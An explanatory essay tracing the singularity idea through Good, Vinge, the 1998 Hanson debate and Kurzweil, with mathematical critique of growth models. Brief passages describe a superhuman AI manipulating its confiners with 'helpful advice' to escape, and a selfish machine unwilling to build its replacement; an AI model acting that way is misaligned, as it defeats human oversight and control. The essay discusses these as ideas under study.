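Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, came to the subject from computing. In a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) suggested that a machine would probably become intellectually superior to a human if it could do its own programming. That year, Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said we should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists Turing's prediction as a forerunner of Good's argument, which added a specific mechanism.

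That mechanism appears in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). Once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur".

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a possible route. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby, and with a little more, that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

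The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. Good had based it on talks of 1962 and 1963 and finished revising it in May 1964, according to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument goes as follows:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
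2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

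The step in the argument from designing machines to designing better ones is fairly strong. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a much better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their design. This assumes that the quality of a design depends mainly on the designer's intelligence. If progress depends more on slow experiments or scarce materials, a cleverer designer may not help much. In a note to the 1962 essay, an editor made the related point that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

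It is harder to get from there to an explosion. Suppose that the first machine takes a year to design its successor and that each machine is better than the one before. At least three things could happen:

- If each machine is 10% better and each design takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially and stays finite at every date.
- If each machine is 10% better and also works 10% faster, the design times add up to only 11 years. Infinitely many generations would fit into that period, and the formula has a finite-time singularity.
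- If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above that of the first machine.

Each of these is consistent with the claim that every machine can design a better one, so Good's "unquestionably" needs a further premise about how large the improvements are and how long they take. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before. He did not claim that intelligence would become infinite.

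Good considered whether intelligence might have a ceiling. He suggested that a very large brain, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a company or country can be too large. But he thought human brains might be limited for physical reasons that would not apply to machines, such as the size of head a body can carry. He considered it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling, and added that if they did, specially bred human geniuses might find a way to remove it.

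Good also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

B. V. Bowden, who had written about early computers, remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He had little evidence for this guess. He still thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Neither this forecast nor his guess of 1978 came true.

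### The condition about docility

People often leave out Good's condition, as James Barrat remarks in a book extract that Gizmodo published as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* prints the famous sentence but stops before the condition. Without it, Good seems to promise that the machine will solve every remaining problem, when he promises this only if people can keep control of something much more intelligent than they are.

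Good had already written in 1959 that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted the United Nations to control a single machine, because several might come into conflict. He suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

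Good's condition is somewhat circular. He wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, but they would have good reason to trust its advice only if it were already under control or well disposed towards them. He did not explain how to make it docile in the first place.

Good also began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He apparently thought that the danger of doing without one was greater than the danger of losing control of it. Von Neumann had expressed a similar worry in 1955, that existing institutions could not cope with technology, but he did not look to machines for the answer.

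### Three separate ideas

By 1965, Ulam had described a break in history in his obituary of von Neumann, von Foerster's group had published in *Science* a formula that goes to infinity, and Good had described runaway growth in machine intelligence. Ulam and von Foerster's group both used the word "singularity", but they meant different things by it. Barrat notes that Good never used it.

None of these ideas implies either of the others. A nuclear war could have ended human affairs as von Neumann knew them without any machine intelligence or infinite quantity. The doomsday formula did not involve computers, and it made the future up to 2026 look more predictable than it was. An intelligence explosion could change the world completely and still level off before any quantity came close to infinity.

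Good came closest to combining the idea of a machine runaway with that of a break beyond which people cannot picture human life when he wrote that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". But he did not develop the thought, and he did imagine some of the consequences, including overpopulation from the elimination of disease and unemployment caused by cheap robots.

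## How Vinge made the singularity about superhuman intelligence, 1982 to 1993

In the early 1980s, Vernor Vinge connected the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good had described with the word "singularity", which Good had not used. Ulam had already written of a singularity, but without mentioning intelligent machines. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. His first published account of the idea is partly a complaint about the trouble it causes novelists.

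### From a conference panel to a novel

In a 2001 interview with the science fiction magazine Locus, Vinge recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The panel was probably at AAAI-82, an artificial intelligence conference. In a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge mentions that an audience member at AAAI-82 thought one version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

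The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, which quotes the interview, lists a column by Vinge in the January 1983 issue of Omni, an American science magazine, as its earliest citation. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012) reproduces the page and also presents it as the first use. The dictionary's editors are still looking for an earlier one. Ulam's 1958 sentence arguably fits the first part of their definition, which describes technological innovation that radically transforms society. But the column seems to be the first printed use of the word for a change caused by superhuman intelligence.

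Vinge wrote in Omni that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a singularity as "impenetrable" as the middle of a black hole, and people could no longer understand the world. He believed that this prospect already troubled some science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

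The comparison runs together two parts of a black hole. "Impenetrable" describes the event horizon better than it describes the centre.

Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) fits the image of a black hole's horizon more closely. Its characters have spent a very long period in stasis, during which no time passed for them. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that the rest of humanity apparently went through the singularity during this gap and vanished. The characters cannot observe what happened, just as people outside a black hole cannot see in, so Vinge could write about people who live after the singularity without having to describe it.

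Other writers soon used the word more loosely. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", the singularity is a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people, which could happen without superhuman intelligence.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, set out his full argument at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March of that year. He began with four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

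- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since only one has to work. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, and he based his forecast on the steady rate at which hardware had improved for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So that his own forecast would not always be thirty years away, Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

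Vinge thought that people might reach superhuman intelligence before computers did. He called improving people with the help of machines "intelligence amplification", and thought it was probably much easier than pure artificial intelligence, because human beings have already solved the hardest problems of development. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and thought that the internet might bring about the singularity first.

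Vinge argued that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that minds able to do this much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. They would also create even more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale".

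Good's argument lacked a premise about how large the improvements are and how long they take. Vinge supplied only the part about how long they take. He called the result "an exponential runaway", presumably using "exponential" loosely, since generations that shorten by a constant proportion suggest hyperbolic growth instead.

The last step gives the singularity its name. Vinge described it as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He offered little direct support for this. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he said he had only analogies, and he chose the rise of humankind.

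Fast progress does not necessarily make the old models fail. Computer hardware had improved extremely fast for decades, yet Vinge thought its future predictable enough to base his dates on. The philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones (Chalmers, in *The Singularity*), and his definition does not require anyone's models to fail.

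### What Vinge changed in von Neumann's idea

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and treated "singularity" as von Neumann's own word, although Ulam had only paraphrased the conversation. He thought von Neumann meant normal technological progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In the Locus interview he acknowledged that both ideas involve an unknowable future, but said the fundamental reason was different. In his version, the future is unknowable because technology creates something smarter than human.

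Vinge's meaning was much narrower than Ulam's. Ulam's sentence could describe almost any upheaval that technology causes, but Vinge's meaning excludes those that leave humans as the most intelligent beings. In 1998, for example, Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become too complex for people and progress would level off.

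Vinge was not entirely consistent about the essence of the singularity, however. Later in the 1993 paper he said it was the "intellectual runaway". A drug that made its users somewhat cleverer than anyone has ever been would produce superhumanity, but it would lead to a runaway only if those users could then find a better drug.

### Fast minds and better minds

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which a person is locked at home, with limited contact with the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Four years for the prisoner would be about two minutes for the captors.

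Vinge called this fast thinking weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind at a higher clock speed. He found it hard to say exactly what it would be, but he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight.

Only strong superhumanity gives much reason to expect a world that we could not understand. A weakly superhuman mind might do a century's work in an hour, but it would be the sort of work that people do, which we know quite a lot about. The dog example is a reason to doubt that the weak kind leads automatically to the strong. Vinge thought that too much speculation relied on the weak kind and that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity.

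Vinge did offer some guesses about strong superhumanity, though it lay beyond what he called "an opaque wall across the future". He thought such minds would communicate at many bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and the extent of a single self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought our notions of good and evil might not apply to them, because those notions assume isolated, unchanging minds connected only by low-bandwidth links.

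### Signs that it is not coming

Vinge also predicted that, if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements required. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would probably look like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

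He gave two reasons why this might happen. The first was that machines might be unable to think as people do, as John Searle and Roger Penrose (who also proved the singularity theorem) had argued. The second was that brains might be much more powerful than most researchers believed. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than usually assumed, in which case the machines might be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

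Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in about 2005, but this was not really the sign Vinge had described. The main obstacle was heat, and manufacturers continued to increase total performance by using many processors at once.

In 1998 Vinge added a possible obstacle in software, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of that power would improve software by the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim this was true, and he admitted he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

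He did suggest how people might tell which way things were going. If programmers kept designing systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for the most powerful machines, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might be the best way to describe those machines. He guessed well about the method, though that does not settle whether it leads to a singularity. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and engineers train such networks instead of writing out their rules.

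Vinge also listed signs that a singularity was approaching. Machines would take over increasingly high-level work until there was true technological unemployment. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster.

### A failed model, a shock wave and an avalanche

The images that Vinge used for the singularity correspond to different technical meanings.

When Vinge wrote of old models that fail, he was using the word much as mathematicians and physicists do. In 1998 he explained that he had borrowed it as a metaphor from general relativity, where it had no doubt come from mathematics. He meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and he agreed that the word's greatest weakness was suggesting this. His singularity therefore fits the general mathematical definition but need not be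 a blow-up.

This explanation is more modest than the metaphor of the opaque wall. If people need a more complicated description, one may exist, and someone may find it before the event.

When Vinge began writing in the 1960s, he could easily find ideas that would take decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed to be about eighteen months. He compared the singularity to "the shock in a compressible flow", which moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed. A shock is a thin layer in which the speed, pressure and density of a gas change abruptly. Just above the speed of sound, it stands well ahead of a blunt object, and it moves closer as the object speeds up.

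This image does involve a blow-up. Suppose that each car on a road keeps a constant speed, and that the speed drops by 0.1 m/s with every metre along the road, so that the cars behind are catching up with those in front. The drop in speed per metre, s, obeys s′ = s², the equation for hyperbolic growth. It becomes infinite after ten seconds, when all the cars would be in the same place, although no car has sped up. A shock forms in the same way in the simplest equations for a gas. The change in speed per metre becomes infinite but the speed does not, and in a real gas friction keeps both finite. A singularity of this kind would be an extremely abrupt change between two finite conditions.

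Vinge believed that if the singularity was possible it would happen, because every advance in automation gives its owners such an advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he thought people were free to set the initial conditions, and he compared the singularity to an avalanche, since even the largest avalanche starts with small things. Maxwell's balanced rock is similarly sensitive to small causes.

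Vinge's comparison of the singularity to an avalanche that people can nudge does not fit well with his image of an opaque wall across the future. A nudge is useful only to someone who has some idea of its effects, which the wall implies people can't foresee. Vinge saw this difficulty and conceded that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

Vinge expected unpredictability mainly because the new minds would be more intelligent than ours. A good argument supports part of this. If a club chess player could always predict a grandmaster's next move, she could play it herself and would be as strong as the grandmaster. So a mind that is better than ours at some task must, at least sometimes, do things we would not have thought of.

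But the club player can predict the result very well. If she has a rating of 1,600 and the grandmaster has one of 2,600, the standard formula for chess ratings gives him an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−1000/400)) = 0.997,

where a draw counts as half a win. She does not know how he will beat her, but she can be almost certain that he will. The gap in skill is what makes the result predictable, and against another player rated 1,600 she would have much less idea who was going to win. In a simple enough game, skill makes even more predictable. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

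So greater intelligence may make an agent's results easier to predict, even though it makes the agent's methods harder to predict. An engineer who could predict a superhuman engineer's designs in detail would not need his help. Even if she can't, she might reasonably predict that his bridge will stand.

Predictions of this sort depend on knowing the goal. The rules of chess define winning, and players normally want to win, but the formula doesn't help if the grandmaster is trying to lose to please a sponsor. The forecaster must also be able to describe the result. The club player knows what checkmate is, but someone in the year 1000 could not have predicted that engineers would build a good search engine, however capable he thought they were.

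### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiastic about radical technological change.

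Vinge had found that people usually doubted whether machines could equal human minds. These commentators mostly accepted that machines could, but objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Bostrom pointed out that this claim is very strong, because it means we cannot know more about the world after the singularity than the little we know now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to bring about a good singularity, since nobody could anticipate the effects of present actions. He thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if there were several competing agents, we could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour.

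Bostrom also had a more general method of prediction. People will create the first superintelligence, so unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they give it. It will also be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out what the world would be like if each one were realised as fully as possible. Like the club player's prediction, this one is about results, so it needs no insight into the superintelligence's methods.

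Other participants argued that knowledge can be partial. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that a forecast need not be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to give him a very high probability. Nielsen added that the laws of physics and the theory of computation limit what any mind can do. The programmer Hal Finney used the common comparison between people and insects to argue that butterflies know nothing of human society, but they avoid large animals, including people, which is a successful prediction for their purposes (Finney and colleagues).

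Hanson questioned a similar comparison, in which posthumans are to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can and already have sciences of the mind that apply to more than human minds. He thought the many possibilities made the future hard to predict but not impossible, and he complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point.

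Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position as the claims that people will plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for some years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no greater than a human mind, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because it drew on a vast amount of processing it was not aware of.

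A post that Vinge wrote on 19 September can support a better defence of the strong version. Other participants had suggested that "horizon" was a better word than "singularity", because a horizon recedes as people approach it, and people whose intelligence was growing would keep seeing further. Vinge agreed that it might look this way to someone who became superhuman, but he objected that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person. A human child develops from an embryo of four cells, and it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved on to better things. If minds can divide and merge like the processes in a large computer network, the notion of a persistent self may not apply to them.

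This is a problem for Bostrom's method, which needs agents that last long enough to have stable values and carry them out. The method also assumes that the creators make no serious mistake. Bostrom acknowledged that it might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value, and that people might be unable to imagine what life in such a world would be like.

Vinge's argument supports the view that forecasts will become much vaguer after strong superhumanity arrives, and that they will fail first on the questions people care about most, such as what life will be like and for whom. It doesn't show that there is a date beyond which nobody can say anything, because even minds that merge and divide need energy and cannot send signals faster than light. Better measurements slightly push back the prediction horizon in Maxwell's unstable systems, but pushing back Vinge's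 would take better theories about minds.

### The argument about speed

Hanson accepted the milder claim about understanding, and in a post of 7 September he called timing the central issue. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become incomprehensible to us over a billion years, but Vinge thought something similar was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two objections. Progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

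Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers might still contribute too little to matter. If their total power became thousands or millions of times greater than humanity's, he said, the effect could be quite different. Hanson replied that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing as fast as it was then, the economy would double about every two years. That would be far faster than any growth on record, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

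The philosopher Max More raised a related objection, that a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments and would need slower people and companies to cooperate. He expected a surge in progress but no discontinuity.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, observed that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular. In the growth equation of the first section, x′ = 0.1x² reaches infinity in year 10. If we subtract 0.001x³, growth stops at x = 100. The two curves are hard to tell apart for most of the decade, and x reaches 10 only about three months later with the resistance. The resistance must increase faster than the growth term. If it were proportional to x, it would either prevent growth from the start or delay the infinity. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, and that his version of the singularity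 did not require anything infinite.

On 16 September Hanson gave up. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep the discussion focused, but he now concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This seems a little harsh, since Vinge also claimed that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, which concerns the kind of change and not only its size. But Hanson was right that Vinge had not defended his opinions about speed and did not count them as part of the concept.

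### Vinge's later views

Vinge came to treat the singularity as one scenario among several. On 15 September 1998 he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. His first was a very hard takeoff, an extremely rapid transition that would start in a large network of small computers. His second was that programmers never learn to manage complexity, so no singularity occurs. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle transition in which humanity and its machines gradually form a kind of superorganism.

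He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. He thought one of the few really deadly possibilities was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, each believing that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. As they spied on each other, the race might come down to a few final hours in which both took very large risks.

In the 2001 interview Vinge said that almost all his science fiction since the Omni column had dealt with the singularity. Some of it is set in a "Slow Zone" where superhuman intelligence is impossible, technology stops advancing after a few hundred years, and people look back on our period as the "era of failed dreams". He later discussed with the interviewer Adam Ford how people might improve the odds of a good outcome, which assumes they can foresee something about it. Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, more than six years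 before the end of his date range for the singularity.

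## Kurzweil's singularity and exponential growth, 1999 to 2024

Vinge connected the singularity with superhuman intelligence, but Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did more than anyone else to make the idea famous. Kurzweil developed the first software that could read print in almost any typeface. He began to study technological trends because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. He uses growth curves to argue that an event he calls the Singularity will occur in 2045. But these curves are exponential or similar, so they stay finite at every date, and it is not obvious what would be singular about 2045.

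### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil first stated his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he claimed that as order increases exponentially, the time between important events gets shorter. He gave a fuller version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). "Returns" are the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of an evolutionary process, and he counts both biological evolution and technology as evolutionary processes.

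Kurzweil argues that returns grow exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the percentage growth rate itself rises. He calls this double exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. But he argues that when one paradigm nears its limits, another takes over and overall growth continues. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers from five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

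Kurzweil thought this process would not run out of resources as rabbits do in a new habitat, because each stage creates better tools, and human ingenuity and changing markets supply new options. These are good reasons to expect people to look for a successor when a technology stalls, but weaker reasons to expect them to find one in time, and four earlier transitions are few to generalise from. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but commercial processors still use silicon transistors.

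### The equations

In an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, turned the law into equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W increases at a rate proportional to V. So W′ = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, which he assumes grows exponentially at a rate g, and makes the increase in knowledge proportional to spending as well. This gives

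W′ = a exp(gt) W,

where a is a constant, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp((a/g) exp(gt)).

This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil says. The 2001 essay mistakenly gives a formula of the form (b^(ct))^(dt) at this point. This formula simplifies to b^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially.

The extra exponential comes entirely from the assumption about spending. Kurzweil says that people spend more because computers improve, but in his equations spending follows a fixed schedule regardless of W. If spending were instead proportional to some positive power of W, however small, W′ would be proportional to a power of W greater than 1, and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date. His verbal argument, taken literally, may therefore imply a mathematical singularity, although his equations do not produce one.

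The results are very sensitive to the strength of the feedback:

| W′ is proportional to | Growth of W |
|---|---|
| ln W | slightly faster than a straight line |
| W | exponential |
| W ln W | double exponential |
| W² | infinite at a finite date |

Kurzweil considers W² in the appendix but rejects it, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy and because the data match a double exponential. He prefers W′ = W + W ln W, where the extra term represents a network effect. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put the value of a network of n users at n², but Kurzweil argues for n ln n. He gives the solution as exp(exp(t)), which actually solves W′ = W ln W. The correct solution is exp(C exp(t) − 1), where C depends on the starting value. This is also a double exponential, so the error does not affect his conclusion about the form of growth.

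The feedback could also be much weaker than he assumes. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, exponential improvements in the inputs to chess programs produced only linear improvements in play. If designing machines follows the same pattern, the first row of the table applies and there is no explosion.

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to the data for real machines. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

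10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The physicist Theodore Modis doubts that the double exponential is real. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he notes that it appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. He thinks each follows its own S-curve, and the ratio of two S-curves can easily grow more slowly than an exponential.

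The forecast for 2023 was too high. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card at the time cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision, or 7 × 10¹⁴ at its lowest precision. This is between 25 and 200 times less per dollar than forecast.

Kurzweil chose 2023 as a milestone because he estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, questions how anyone arrives at such equivalences. An error in the number would not change the forecast much. Kurzweil estimated that simulating every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, and the curve reaches this only about nine years later. But if a brain's abilities depend mainly on how it is organised, the date when computers match its speed is a poor guide to when they will match its intelligence. Kurzweil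 agreed that hardware was not sufficient, and he expected scientists to obtain the software by reverse engineering the brain.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that this rate doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

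10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate is lower for most of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years. Kurzweil seems to use the same shortcut when he claims that a century's worth of progress will take 25 calendar years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With a smooth rise, it takes about 30 years.

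By either method, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, close to the factor of a thousand that Kurzweil gives. The Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) instead compares the next 90 years with the last 10,000. If the rate of progress had always doubled every decade, the last 10,000 years would contain only about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

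Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates the doubling by saying that the first 20 years' worth of progress after 2000 will take 14 years and the next 20 years' worth only seven. The historian Michael Bess objects that continuing this sequence soon leads to absurdity (Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*). If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. But Kurzweil's rule doesn't imply that they keep halving. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, the first four intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

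A year of progress is harder to define. Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts is doubling, but twice as many shifts need not change people's lives twice as much. Someone born in the 1880s who died in the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. It isn't clear that anyone born later has seen several times as much change, as the rule would require.

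### What happens in 2029 and 2045

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He described this period as neither utopian nor dystopian, and as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology.

His two main dates, 2029 and 2045, refer to different events. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly made a much broader prediction, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He says that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

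The appendix suggests where the billion comes from. People were already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation, enough for a billion machines at $1,000 each. On Kurzweil's curve, a $1,000 machine matches all human brains combined in about 2049, so a year's spending would then buy a billion times the computing power of those brains. In 2045 it would buy only about 24 million times their power. The date of the Singularity is therefore roughly when a smooth curve passes a level that Kurzweil considers large enough, and the curve does nothing unusual there.

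His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. It puts more emphasis on the merger, in which people would connect their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud. It also puts the gain in computing power at millions of times, not a billion.

### A rupture without an infinity

Kurzweil has repeatedly said that nothing in his forecast becomes infinite. In the 2001 essay he wrote that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates remain finite. He repeated this in the 2005 book, but added that the changes would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. In an email that the blogger Kevin Drum quoted in *The Singularity* (2005), he said that neither an exponential nor a double exponential reaches a mathematical singularity.

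*Machines of Loving Grace* says that a singularity is usually a point where a function goes to infinity, that Kurzweil's function is the rate of progress, and that the trend he describes is exponential. An exponential trend has no such point, because its value is finite at every finite time.

Kurzweil encouraged the confusion by explaining the word with a graph of 1/x in his book. The following year he changed the comparison, saying in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor refers to a black hole's event horizon and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant" (Kurzweil, 2006). The event horizon suits his meaning better because people who merge with machines would experience continuous progress, like a person falling through the horizon of a large black hole, while those who do not would see a break.

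For Kurzweil, then, a singularity depends on how fast change is relative to how fast people can adapt to it. In 2005 he wrote that new paradigms such as the World Wide Web took about a decade to reach mass adoption. If that time halves every decade, it will be about seven and a half months by 2045. People who need several years to retrain could not keep up, even though the curve remains smooth.

### Does an exponential curve have a knee?

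Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. His critics replied that an exponential has no such point, because every part of the curve has the same shape apart from its vertical scale. If a quantity doubles every year, for example, its graph ten years from now will be the same as today's with every number on the vertical axis multiplied by 1,024.

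Modis drew the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. In *Singularity is near*, amitp (2005) noticed that the knee always appears near the right-hand edge of the graph, so people always think it has just happened. He quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that if we redraw the graph five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years.

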